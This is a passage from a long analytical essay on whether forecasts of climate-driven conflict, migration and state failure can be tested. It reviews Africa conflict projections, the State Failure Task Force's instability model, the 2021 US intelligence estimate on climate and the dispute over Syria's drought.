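This is because, in the model, violence rises by about 11 per cent when the past six months were one standard deviation hotter than normal. It rises by about 40 per cent when political rights are one point worse on a seven-point scale, and by about 76 per cent when a cell's population doubles.

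The definition of "normal" also matters. Witmer and colleagues compared each period with the previous 30 years, to allow for the possibility that people adapt. If temperatures rise by 0.03°C a year, every year is a little under 0.5°C hotter than the average of the previous 30. The year 2060 is 0.9°C hotter than 2030, but both count as equally unusual in the model, so steady warming doesn't increase projected violence over time. The 2009 study assumed the opposite, that each additional degree does as much harm as the last, however long people have had to get used to it. Neither study tested its assumption over the decades it projects.

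Witmer and colleagues also ran their model with simulated past temperatures, which followed the real warming trend but not the real local weather. They found the link with violence only when they used the observed temperatures. This suggests that the link did not appear just because temperatures and violence were both rising. But it also suggests that local hot spells mattered more than the warming trend, and a projection to 2065 depends mainly on that trend.

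The large estimated effect of political rights may not be entirely causal. Wars can lead governments to restrict rights, and countries with few rights may be violent for other reasons. Witmer and colleagues used the previous year's rights to reduce the first problem, but a government that expects a rebellion may restrict rights before it starts. The gap between the scenarios shows how sensitive the model is to political rights, but it may not match the amount of violence that political reform would prevent.

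Results for single countries can be artefacts. Witmer and colleagues project that South Sudan will become less violent even in the pessimistic scenario, which they attribute to having few observations for such a young country. Its civil war began in December 2013, a year after their data end.

Hoch (2021), in *Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios*, tested the contribution of climate data more directly by running the same model with and without them. The model uses random forests trained on conflicts from 1995 to 2015, and its conflict projections for each year feed into the next. Its climate data cover rainfall, evaporation, floods and soil moisture, but not heat. In tests on past data, the model gave a random conflict case a higher risk than a random peaceful case 91 per cent of the time without climate data and 90 per cent of the time with them.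 The tests split the data at random instead of by date, which made them easier than a real forecast.

Past conflict was the most important predictor, followed by the quality of government, and climate measures were the least important. In the projections, climate change raised the risk of conflict in northern Africa and much of eastern Africa, and lowered it in the west and the northern Sahel. An average for the whole continent would partly hide these opposite effects. The projections rely on a single climate model, though, and other models differ on which parts of Africa will become wetter or drier.

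Conflict becomes less common in many areas in the more optimistic scenarios. Hoch warns that this is partly because the pathways' projections of economic growth in Africa are too high, even in the pessimistic SSP3. The projections of government quality also rely partly on income, so overestimating growth lowers the projected risk of conflict both directly and through government quality.

Conigliani, Costantini and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the climate-conflict risk in Africa along climate-related scenarios*, found a stronger role for climate. Besides long-term warming, they measured how often each of 2,653 grid cells was unusually dry or wet during the growing season of its main crops, when bad weather damages harvests most. They also let conditions in one cell affect its neighbours, as when herders move in search of water.

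Their model separates places where conflict is practically impossible, such as empty desert, from places where it could happen. The expected number of conflict events in a cell is

(1 − π) × e^(α + Xβ)

π is the probability that the cell belongs to the first group, X stands for climate and social conditions, and the model estimates α and β from past data. Suppose the second part of the formula equals 4 in two cells, and π is 0.95 in a desert cell and 0.2 in a farming one. The model expects 0.2 events in the desert and 3.2 in the farming area. If a dry growing season raises the second part by half, it adds 0.1 events in the desert and 1.6 in the farming area.

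Conigliani and colleagues project more conflict events than earlier studies, and even more when they include effects on neighbouring cells. Most of the climate effect comes through farming. The climate effect is larger in scenarios with high inequality between places and intensive use of resources, so even here the development pathway helps determine how much harm the climate does. The study gives good reason to think that models with only annual averages of rain or heat miss some of the effect, though its higher projections are not evidence that it is more accurate.

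### Conflict and growth reinforcing each other

Witmer and colleagues, like Hoch, keep the pathway's social and economic conditions unchanged when they compare different climates. A country in their models can become much hotter or drier without becoming any poorer. This leaves out one of the main ways warming might cause conflict, and Buhaug's models that held income fixed have a similar problem. The finding that climate contributes little is therefore partly a result of how these models were designed.

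Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023), in *The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, simulated conflict and growth together, so that war makes countries poorer and poverty makes war more likely. Conigliani and colleagues report that including this feedback lowers expected income over the century by about 25 per cent. The reduction is especially large in SSP3 and SSP4, where Petrova and colleagues expect the most conflict. Projections that take the pathways' income figures as given probably understate the risk of conflict in those scenarios.

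Ferguson, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*, added warming to this loop. They estimated from historical data how temperature, growth and conflict affect one another, then applied the results to projections from many climate models. Under high emissions (RCP 7.0), they estimate that warming may raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 13.0). The share of countries whose economies shrink over the century as a whole would rise by 12.2 percentage points (2.0 to 27.5).

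On a continent of 54 countries, 5.1 points means about three more countries in conflict at any time, with an interval from practically none to seven. For economic decline, the central estimate is between six and seven more countries, with an interval from one to fifteen. These ranges support the claim of a serious risk, but they are too wide for planning around a specific number of wars.

Ferguson and colleagues attribute roughly 82 per cent of the additional conflict, or 4.2 of the 5.1 points, to the interaction between conflict and growth. The direct effect of warming accounts for only about 0.9 points. In 2009, two of them helped project a direct effect of about 6 points by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the newer one suggests that economic damage is now the main reason to expect more war.

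The interaction, in which conflict slows growth and slower growth causes further conflict, accounts for only 14 per cent of the projected losses in GDP. Warming causes the rest directly. If lost growth adds to conflict in proportion, the direct damage accounts for 3.6 of the 4.2 points and the interaction for the other 0.6. The proportions could be quite different if countries fall into a trap beyond some threshold, and Ferguson and colleagues report evidence that such a trap is emerging.

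That first link is hard to estimate. If heat lowers a country's income by 1 per cent and then does no further harm, income is still only 1 per cent lower after 75 years. If heat cuts annual growth from 3 to 2 per cent, income after 75 years is less than half what it would have been. A few decades of data can't easily distinguish lasting damage to growth from a series of temporary losses, yet which one a projection assumes has a large effect on the poverty, and therefore the war, that it predicts.

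The second link, from income to conflict, may also change. In 2010 Burke and colleagues hoped that Africa's economic and political progress would continue and make future warming less dangerous. Miguel (2025), who co-wrote both the 2009 and the 2025 study, warns that slow global growth since 2020 is "perilous" because higher and more stable incomes make societies less sensitive to climate shocks.

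## Can state failure be forecast, and does climate stress help to predict it?

Complete collapses of government are too rare to forecast with statistics. In 1994 US Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states fail, and the CIA set up a group of independent researchers, the State Failure Task Force, to do it. *State Failure Task Force Report* (Esty, Goldstone and colleagues, 1998) lists only 18 states that had completely collapsed in 40 years. The task force therefore adopted the broad definition described earlier, which gave it 127 cases. As a result, its forecasts of "state failure" are mostly forecasts of wars and coups.

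### A method from medicine

The task force borrowed the case-control method from medicine. Doctors who study a rare cancer often compare patients with similar people who don't have it, because waiting for healthy people to fall ill would take too long. The task force's best-known model appears in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010). They found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, after merging events that overlapped or followed one another within five years. An episode began in 1.9 per cent of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the data (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Reliable data from two years before the onset existed for 117 episodes.

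For each of these, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region and period. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they chose three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data from 1967. Because the countries were matched by region, the model couldn't score well just by predicting more crises in Africa than in Europe.

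They tried many variables and kept four. The table shows how much each multiplies the odds of instability two years later.

| Predictor | Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 | 13.5–101 |
| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more neighbours in conflict, against fewer | 22 | 3.4–142 |
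| Infant mortality | High (75th percentile), against low (25th) | 6.6 | 2.9–15 |
| State-led discrimination | Present, against absent | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

A partial democracy holds competitive elections, but either the elections are not fully free and fair or political participation is not fully open. In a factional system, rival blocs refuse to compromise and treat politics as winner-takes-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup.

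Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a full autocracy with low infant mortality has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crisis. A partial democracy with factionalism would have 37 times the odds, which is a chance of about 3.6 per cent. If it also had high infant mortality, the chance would rise to about 20 per cent.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders partly judge factionalism by low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model might be predicting violence from earlier violence. To check this, Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type did not change significantly. That answers most of the objection, although coders who know that a state later failed may still judge its earlier politics more harshly.

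Infant mortality is an example of a predictor that isn't a cause. Esty and colleagues were certain that infant deaths do not directly cause political crises, and compared them to the canary in a coal mine. They used infant mortality because it was the best single indicator of living standards, though income per person worked almost as well.

The model correctly classified a little over 80 per cent of both the crises and the stable cases. With data from four years beforehand instead of two, it classified 75 per cent correctly. A ten-variable model that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin designed for civil wars classified about 71 per cent correctly on the same data.

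### About seven correct warnings in a hundred

A model with 80 per cent accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of both failures and non-failures, and failures occur in 2 per cent of country-years, only about one in 13 of its warnings will be correct.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
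| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings are right, or between 7 and 8 in 100. The model wrongly flags only a fifth of the stable cases, but there are so many stable cases that false alarms far outnumber correct warnings. Esty and colleagues thought effective policy required more than 90 per cent accuracy, but even at 90 per cent, only about 16 warnings in 100 would be right.

Goldstone and colleagues got results very close to this arithmetic when they tested the model. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated its coefficients using only earlier data, then ranked the countries not already in crisis by risk. The highest-risk fifth included 18 of the 21 crises that followed. But 233 of the 251 country-years in that fifth remained stable, so about 7 per cent of the warnings were right.

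The ranking was still informative. Each year it picked out about 25 countries, of which nearly two became unstable, while the other 100 or so had only three crises in the whole decade. Choosing a fifth of the countries at random would have caught about four of the decade's 21 crises. A foreign ministry could reasonably use such a list to decide where to send more analysts, but not to decide which embassies to evacuate.

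Some of the false alarms were also just early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries that enter the highest-risk tenth have a crisis within five years. If a country is flagged five years in a row and fails in the fifth, that is counted as four false alarms and one correct forecast.

The study also found that 87 per cent of country-years in the highest-risk tenth of its case-control sample led to a crisis, but this figure needs more caution. Crises made up a quarter of the sample but are only about one in 50 country-years in reality, so each stable case in the sample represents roughly 17 real ones. The highest-risk tenth contained about 41 crises and 6 stable cases. Multiplying the stable cases by 17 gives 41 crises among about 143 country-years, or 29 per cent.

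The test on 1995–2004 was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers estimated the coefficients only from earlier years, but they had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 crises. The other four crises are a fairer test, and three of them were in the highest-risk fifth. This is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to show how well the model forecasts.

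### The model after 2004

The model has performed less well since its original test. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a reassessment of the model, found that its predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of that test. We would expect this if the choice of variables had partly fitted that decade. Luck may also have contributed, because 18 successes out of 21 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 65 to 95 per cent.

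The Arab uprisings of 2011 don't fully explain the decline, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*. Forecasts of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict worsened in a similar way, which suggests that the causes of instability had changed.

The uprisings do show a weakness in the model's design. Esty and colleagues had classed Egypt, Libya, Syria and Tunisia as autocracies in 1996, and the 2010 model treats full autocracy as one of the two most stable regime types. Any of these countries that was still a full autocracy in 2009 would have scored as low-risk on the most important predictor. The model also relies on slow-changing conditions and two-year-old data, so it could not pick up protests that spread from one country to the next within weeks.

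The task force has nevertheless used models of this kind since about 2005. Its two-year forecasts are roughly 80 per cent accurate, according to slides from Parus Analytics. This figure is an AUC, the same measure Hoch used. It is based on comparing pairs of cases, so it does not mean that 80 per cent of warnings are right. The task force has collected about 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to be important predictors.

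### What the task force found about the environment

Drought was not among those few. Esty and colleagues found that drought was correlated with state failure but added nothing to a model that already included living standards, openness to trade and level of democracy. Goldstone and colleagues likewise found that drought damage was not statistically significant when they added it to their four variables. The tests of conflict early-warning systems described earlier had much the same result.

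As with conflict, drought may still do harm that another predictor already reflects, in this case infant mortality. Researchers who compare countries two years before a crisis will also miss a drought that helps bring down a government within months.

The task force had doubted from the start that it would find a direct link between environmental damage and state failure. It tested deforestation and the supply of fresh water, and neither was significantly related to state failure. Hauge and Ellingsen, however, linked deforestation, soil degradation and lack of fresh water to civil war between 1980 and 1992. They counted every year of a war, while the task force counted only outbreaks. If environmental damage makes wars last longer without starting new ones, both results could be right. Esty and colleagues trusted their own study more, which covered a longer period and included trade, but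 they considered the two models essentially incomparable.

They then tried a two-step model. In the first step, the harm from an environmental change depends on vulnerability (how exposed people's livelihoods are) and capacity (how well the government and society can respond). In the second, that harm raises the risk of state failure.

They illustrated the first step with the El Niño droughts of 1991–92. North-eastern Brazil and Zimbabwe had about the same warning time, loss of rain and vulnerability. Brazilian officials acted early and the region lost little of its output, but Zimbabwe did not use the forecast and lost 80 per cent of its maize. Many analysts attributed the difference to capacity. Yet Goldstone and colleagues list no episode of instability in Zimbabwe between 1988 and 2003. This is only one case, but it shows that a disastrous harvest need not lead to state failure.

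The task force tested the first step statistically with data from 1980 to 1990. It measured harm by infant mortality, vulnerability by dependence on farming, and capacity by telephone lines per person. Faster deforestation was significantly associated with a worse trend in infant mortality, but only when the model included vulnerability and capacity. Soil degradation was associated with worse infant mortality only where it was both severe and rapid. Elsewhere it was associated with better infant mortality, perhaps because the farming that wore out the soil also fed people.

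Esty and colleagues concluded that environmental damage is indirectly linked to state failure in vulnerable countries with little capacity. The evidence that damage leads to state failure by raising infant mortality is weak. Infant mortality predicts failure because it reflects general living standards, so a rise caused by lost forests would not necessarily make a government more likely to fall. The researchers said they could not tell how large the effect was. They also lacked good data, with reliable records of water quality over time for only 38 countries. Damage to forests and soils comes mainly from land use, so these results are only indirect evidence about climate shocks.

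The task force continued to regard capacity as important. Goldstone and Gurr (2000), in *State Failure Task Force Report, Phase III Findings*, divided it into the state's organisational effectiveness and the legitimacy of its authority, and recommended testing whether these alter the effect of environmental degradation. This was the task force's most promising idea about the environment, but its best-known forecasting model, from 2010, does not measure effectiveness or legitimacy directly and has no term that lets the effect of one condition depend on another.

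### Rankings of fragile states

Governments and aid agencies also use fragility indices, which combine many indicators into a score for each country. Brookings, an American think tank, describes its index of state weakness as a "descriptive model" that gives a snapshot of how effective states are relative to one another. People often read a poor ranking on a fragility index as a prediction of collapse, but the Brookings index doesn't specify an event, date or probability. A country could therefore rank among the weakest for 20 years without collapsing, and that wouldn't prove the index wrong.

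A researcher could turn an index into a forecast by assigning each score a probability of a new crisis within two years, and then check the forecast against the task force's list. The test would have to exclude countries already in crisis, because an index that includes current violence will rank them as fragile without predicting anything.

Other researchers study fragility and climate hazards together. New Security Beat's *The Double Burden of Climate Exposure and State Fragility* introduces a report for the American aid agency USAID that maps the places where both are high. The researchers write that they "sidestep" the debate over whether climate causes conflict. War on the Rocks' *Stretched Thin* explains that the overlap matters because climate hazards can force a fragile government to divert scarce resources to relief or adaptation. That is a sensible reason to send help to these places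 first, but it isn't evidence that they are more likely to fail than equally fragile places with fewer climate hazards.

### The 2021 intelligence estimate

The US intelligence agencies also looked for countries that combine high exposure with little capacity. On 21 October 2021, ODNI, the office that oversees them, released their first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security*. It covers the period to 2040 and names 11 countries "of great concern": Afghanistan, Myanmar, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Nicaragua, Colombia and Iraq. It also lists two regions, Central Africa and the small island states of the Pacific.

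The council expects heat, drought and storms to threaten energy, food and water supplies and people's health in the 11 countries. It thinks this will probably worsen poverty, ethnic tensions and dissatisfaction with governments, and so raise the risk of instability and migration. It also warns of disputes between countries over shared rivers, migration, the Arctic, and attempts by a single country to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

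The council adopts the US government scientists' high confidence in projections of global temperature and their moderate confidence in projections of regional extremes. It has only low to moderate confidence in its own judgements about how these changes will affect national security, and about when and where tensions may arise. It declines to project a total number of climate migrants, because migration has many causes and regional climate models are uncertain. Others were quoting estimates of 200 million or a billion.

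Confidence, though, describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of an event. The council expresses probability with words such as "likely" and "probably", and gives no percentages for instability. Some of its judgements are still precise enough to score.

| Judgement | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| Warming will most likely reach 1.5°C around 2030 | Yes, with an agreed way of averaging temperatures |
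| No island nation is forecast to disappear by 2040 | Yes |
| Growing activity in the Arctic is unlikely to lead to outright conflict | Yes, with a definition of conflict and an end date |
| Cross-border migration probably will increase | Only in part: it gives a direction but no measure or starting year |
| Climate change is likely to increase the risk of instability in Central Africa | No: it gives no event or probability, and nobody can observe the risk without climate change |

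The judgements about how societies will respond to climate stress are the hardest to score. Counting wars is not enough to test them, or the projected increase in African civil wars by 2030.

Most of the 11 countries on the list were unstable long before 2021, which makes the list harder to test than it looks. Nine of the 11 appear in Goldstone and colleagues' list of crises between 1955 and 2003, and five were still in crisis when that list ended. The Taliban had taken Kabul two months before the estimate came out. Someone who ignored the climate would also have expected trouble in most of these countries, so further crises there would do little to show whether the council was right about climate change.

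An annex describes four developments that would change the council's assessment: a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal, a climate disaster that unites the world, military escalation in the Arctic, and a successful attempt to cool the planet. None of them concerns stability in the 11 countries. The council doesn't say, for example, whether ten peaceful years in Honduras despite severe droughts would make it less worried.

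Just Security's *Getting Climate Intelligence Right* argues that the council buried important warnings in the text of its estimate and overlooked how people increase their own vulnerability, for instance by moving to exposed coasts. The second criticism is a little unfair, since the council does mention that Bangladesh, where about a tenth of the population lives on exposed coasts, will probably add more than 20 million people by 2040.

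The council can reasonably reply that it wrote the estimate to help policymakers decide where to act. It argues that building resilience in the 11 countries would be especially helpful, and if that works, it will prevent some of the trouble the estimate warns of. But the council could have recommended the same measures and also given, for example, the probability of a new civil war in each country by 2030.

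## Why can outcomes so rarely settle whether a forecast was right?

When a forecast's date arrives, its defenders and critics can often both claim to have been right. Better records would settle some of these disputes, but others would continue even with a complete count of migrants and battle deaths, because the forecast was about something nobody can count.

### Syria, and the world without a drought

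A projection of climate migration, or of extra wars due to warming, estimates the difference between a world with climate change and one without it, and only one of those worlds ever exists. The Syrian civil war shows how hard it is to agree on such a difference even after the event. The war began in 2011, soon after a severe drought, and *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) summarises 25 peer-reviewed articles that discuss the war and the drought together.

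In the most influential study, *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015), Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues argued that climate change had made a three-year drought as severe as Syria's two to three times more likely. They also argued that the drought contributed to the conflict by ruining harvests and driving farming families to the cities. They estimated that up to 1.5 million people were displaced.

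Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, found little merit in any of the three steps, though the two sides accept much of the same evidence.

| Step | Both sides accept | Kelley and colleagues | Selby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 2007–08 was the region's driest winter on record | Part of a long drying trend | One dry decade where rainfall always varies widely |
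| Migration | Drought made some people leave the north-east | Up to 1.5 million people | Only some of the 40,000–60,000 families who left |
| Uprising | The war had several causes | Migrants added to the pressures behind it | No good evidence that migrants played a part |

The first disagreement is about what the rainfall would have been without climate change. Kelley and colleagues used 25 rain gauges across a region that includes parts of 14 other countries. Selby and colleagues pointed out that only five of the gauges showed a significant drying trend, and that the region as a whole showed none if the record stopped in 1998. Kelley and colleagues replied that tree rings suggest 1998–2012 was the driest 15-year period in the Levant for 900 years (quoted in Werrell and Femia, 2017, *The climate factor in Syrian instability*).

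Both findings can be correct. An exceptionally dry spell at the end of a record looks much the same whether it is the start of a trend or the result of chance. To tell them apart, researchers have to simulate the region's climate without the added greenhouse gases, but individual climate models' estimates of its average rainfall were off by up to 40 per cent.

The migration figures are disputed partly because nobody surveyed the migrants at the time. Selby and colleagues traced the figure of 1.5 million migrants to one Syrian official in a short news report. They think the official meant the number of people affected by the drought. They preferred the UN and government estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 families for 2008–09. Kelley and colleagues replied that a UN office had reported 300,000 families in 2010, and that even this left out people who moved in the months just before the uprising.

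Even a perfect count would not show how many people left because of the drought. About 135,000 people a year were already moving from the Syrian countryside to the cities between 2000 and 2005. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342 per cent overnight. Most of the wheat in the worst-hit province was irrigated, so its farmers needed fuel to run their pumps.

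Suppose 400,000 people left. Of these, 150,000 would have left in any case, and another 100,000 could have coped with either dry fields or expensive diesel, but not both. Those 100,000 would have stayed if either the drought or the price rise had not happened. One researcher can therefore correctly attribute all 100,000 departures to the drought, while another correctly attributes them all to the government.

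The evidence is thinnest on the uprising itself. Kelley and colleagues quoted one displaced farmer. Selby's team held 32 individual and group interviews with Syrian refugees, and only one interview included a claim that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early protests. In March 2011, local leaders in Dara'a, where mass protests began, presented the government with 13 demands, none of which mentioned drought or migrants. Peter Gleick, who had also linked the drought to the war, objected that Selby's sample was small and questioned how it had been chosen. He is right that 32 interviews can't represent the whole of Syria, but those who claim that migrants mattered had even less testimony to support them.

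Later studies have not ended the argument. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022) used satellite images to examine the supposed agricultural collapse and saw no sign that farmers had abandoned land on a large scale (*Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*). According to *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022), this suggests that many migrants went home. But Ash and Obradovich (2019) found more protest in Sunni Arab areas that had become brighter at night since 2005, and they took the added light as a sign that migrants had arrived (*Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset*). López Bremme and Regilme (2025) still analyse Syria as a "climate-exacerbated state collapse" (*Climate Change, Ecocide, and the Rise of Environmental Refugees*).

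To settle whether the drought helped cause Syria's civil war, we would have to know what Syrians would have done in the spring of 2011, with governments falling in Tunisia and Egypt, if they had just had several good harvests. The drought also affected Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, where no widespread violence followed, as Hendrix (2017) notes in *A comment on "Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"*. That shows that drought alone was not enough to cause a war, but not that Syria would have had one without it.

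Werrell and Femia, whose work Selby's team had criticised, replied that they had only ever claimed that the drought made conflict more likely. Suppose it raised the chance of war from 50 to 60 per cent. Across a hundred countries like Syria, that would mean about ten more wars, but the one war that occurred fits a 50 per cent chance about as well as a 60 per cent chance. Selby and colleagues said in their rejoinder that merely claiming the drought contributed is "impossible to falsify, and hence close to meaningless". They added that their own findings don't prove that it contributed nothing.

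A good survey in 2009 would have narrowed down the size of the migration, but even complete data would leave the drought's effect on the war uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the drought. Anyone testing a projection of extra wars by 2050 will have the same difficulty working out whether each war would have happened without climate change.

### Projections with an "if"

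The assumptions behind a projection never all hold, so a mismatch with the outcome rarely shows that the projection was wrong. Suppose a model projects 12,000 additional departures from a district by 2050 if its population doubles and nobody builds irrigation. Instead, the population grows by half, the government irrigates some of the land, and careful researchers estimate that there were 5,000 additional departures.

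The modeller can fairly say that the population figure was wrong. If departures rise in proportion to population, the projection should have been 9,000. The modeller may then attribute the remaining error of 4,000 to irrigation, but if the model has no figure for the effect of irrigation, that explanation would fit an error of any size.

Offering several scenarios makes a miss even less likely. The projections of African violence by Witmer and colleagues range from a decline to a tripling by 2065, depending on the scenario, so almost any outcome will be close to one of them. The scenarios are still useful for planning. To test the model, somebody has to rerun it with the population, politics and emissions that actually occurred and compare the result with the observed violence. Projections are conditional by definition, but this test is possible only if researchers keep the code and measure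 the inputs.

### Waiting until 2050

The World Bank's 2021 Groundswell report projected 216 million climate migrants by 2050. A researcher who was 40 when it was published will be 69 by then, the model will be long out of use, and few funders or journals will have much interest in whether the number was right. Groundswell already has a successor for Africa, which differs from it on whether more warming increases migration there. Even if the old model's projection turns out to be right, that would be little evidence for the accuracy of whichever model governments are using in 2050.

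This also happens in physical science. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested projections of global warming going back to 1970 and noted that progress had made virtually all of the models obsolete.

The things forecasters count can also change. A projection from before 2011 treats Sudan as one country, but it has since split into two. If both are at war in 2030, that is one country at war on the old list and two on the new one. Agencies also change their methods or lose sources of data, as IDMC did in 2025. Careful archiving could solve nearly all of these problems. But the outcome of a forecast for 2050 will not be known until then, after governments have decided whether to build sea walls.

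### How many wars would a test need?

The 2009 projection for Africa described earlier implied that the share of countries at war would rise from 11 to 17 per cent. Leave aside the cause of the rise for a moment, and suppose researchers only want to detect it, by comparing an earlier period with a later one. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding the rise if it is real, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change if there is none. The number of independent country-years they need in each period is roughly

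n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first two numbers come from the 5 and 80 per cent standards, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With shares of 0.11 and 0.17, n is about 521 country-years, which 45 countries supply in less than 12 years.

But country-years are not independent. Suppose a country at war has an 80 per cent chance of still being at war a year later, and a peaceful country has a 2.5 per cent chance of entering a war. Those rates keep about 11 per cent of countries at war. They also mean that a second year of data on the same country adds little new information. The correlation between one year and the next, ρ, is 0.80 − 0.025, or 0.775, and the number of country-years worth one independent observation is

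(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ≈ 7.9

Each period therefore needs about 4,100 country-years, which is some 90 years of data for 45 countries.

Wars also cluster in space, for example when rebels cross a border or a government arms its neighbour's enemies. If the countries form groups of five, and the correlation between any two members of a group is 0.2, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. Each period would then have to last more than 160 years. From 1990 to 2030, these countries provide 1,800 country-years, equivalent to fewer than 130 independent observations.

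These correlations are invented. Comparing the same countries in both periods helps a little, because permanent differences between them cancel out, but the projected rise was gradual. If the share climbs steadily from 11 to 17 per cent over 40 years, its average in the second 20 years is only 3 points higher than in the first. Detecting a gap that small takes about 2,100 independent observations in each period.

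Dividing Africa into thousands of grid cells adds far more rows of data than independent conflicts, because a rebellion that covers 60 cells is still one rebellion, with one set of leaders and one peace agreement. The extra cells help researchers learn where fighting occurs within a war, but they are much less useful for determining whether a warmer continent has more wars.

This obstacle is a lack of data that more funding can't supply. Researchers can improve the records of past wars, but after that they have to wait for new wars to provide more cases.

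### Testing one model against another

The outcome used to check a forecast is often itself an estimate. Suppose censuses show 100,000 people born in country A living in country B in 2010, and 120,000 in 2020, and that 5,000 of the original group died in between. At least 25,000 people must have arrived. But if 30,000 went home during the decade, 55,000 arrived. A forecast of 50,000 arrivals is either double the actual number or nearly right, depending on how many people we assume went home, which the censuses don't record.

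A match between a forecast and demographers' estimates is most misleading when both rest on the same assumption. If demographers fill gaps in their records by assuming that people prefer nearby countries, a gravity model built on the same assumption will match their estimates well even where both are wrong. LISER's model came closest to the estimates that also relied on migration rates.

Researchers without migration records have to use a substitute, such as the night-time lights in the Syrian study. More light may well mean more people, but it can also mean new street lamps. Even if there are more people, they may not be migrants from the drought area. Selby and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 million Iraqi refugees had come to Syria in the years before the war.

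Even the weather data are partly estimated. About a fifth of the monthly rainfall figures for 2004–2012 are missing from the two stations that Selby and colleagues used for north-eastern Syria. They filled the gaps by assuming that each missing month was as wet or dry, relative to normal, as the other months that season. The survey of Uppsala's coders showed similar gaps in death tolls.

All of this depends on data. Censuses, household surveys and rain gauges would help, but they are scarcest in the poor and violent places that most of these forecasts are about.

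### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of migration can change the outcome it predicts. If a warning that 200,000 people are about to flee leads a neighbouring government to close its border, and only 80,000 then apply for asylum, the forecast will look much too high, although it may have been quite accurate about how many people wanted to leave. If the warning instead leads an agency to send food in time, and most families stay at home, the forecast may miss by just as much because it helped people avoid having to flee.

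Governments can also respond to a drought without any forecast of migration or war. Angermayr and colleagues summarise a comparison of Syria, Sudan and Morocco by Marwa Daoudy, who credits Morocco with averting the worst effects of drought by supporting small farmers and exports. A forecaster who had expected unrest in Morocco would have been wrong about its policy, but might still have been right about how drought affects farmers who get no help.

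Aid can make a good model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives each of ten districts a 60 per cent chance of conflict. An aid agency reads the forecast and helps all ten, which halves the risk. Three of them then have a conflict. The model's Brier score for those districts is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 scored by a forecaster who had said 30 per cent and would have been wrong without the aid.

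If modellers then add these outcomes to the data without recording the aid, the next version of the model will rate such districts as safer than they are, and the agency may stop helping them as a result.

Forecasts are meant to be acted on, and action can change the outcome, so this obstacle to testing them can't be removed even in principle. Its importance varies a good deal, though. The forecast of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010 prompted no response large enough to explain the outcome. A forecaster who says that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to identify the aid that prevented it.

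### Heat beyond the record

*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, warns that a model may reproduce recent decades through correlations that break down under new conditions. The same is true of migration models, and their accuracy on past data can't reveal the problem.

A hypothetical district has had between 10 and 30 very hot days a year, and each year 1,000 people have left, plus 20 more for each hot day. Three models fit this record exactly but differ on what happens in a year with 60 hot days. In the first, the pattern continues and 2,200 people leave. In the second, cattle start to die after 35 hot days, each further day adds 200 departures, and 6,700 people leave. In the third, families run out of money for the journey after 35 hot days, each further day reduces departures by 40, and only 700 people leave.

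All three models would score perfectly in a hindcast. Their predictions differ only for years the district has not yet had, which are the years the projection is for. Other places may already be as hot as the district would be in those years, but their people have had generations to adapt, and they may have air conditioning, different crops or a better government.

Past data cannot, even in principle, fully remove this obstacle as long as the future is hotter than the past. It matters less for forecasts a few months ahead, because most conditions stay within the range of recent experience. It also shrinks each time a place has a record-breaking summer, if someone records what people did.

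### Finding a fit afterwards

Researchers have to make many choices that theory doesn't settle. Suppose a team can measure drought in four ways, allow for three different delays, use three definitions of conflict and choose among four sets of control variables. That makes 144 reasonable versions of one study. If drought had no effect at all, about seven of them would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. A team that ran all 144 and published only the most striking result would mislead its readers, even if it reported that result accurately.

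Forecasters can also use such choices to defend a forecast that failed. If a drought isn't followed by war within a year, they can say that the effect may take three years, or that the drought may have caused riots instead. Either explanation may be true, but if a forecast allows for all such explanations, almost no outcome could show that it was wrong.

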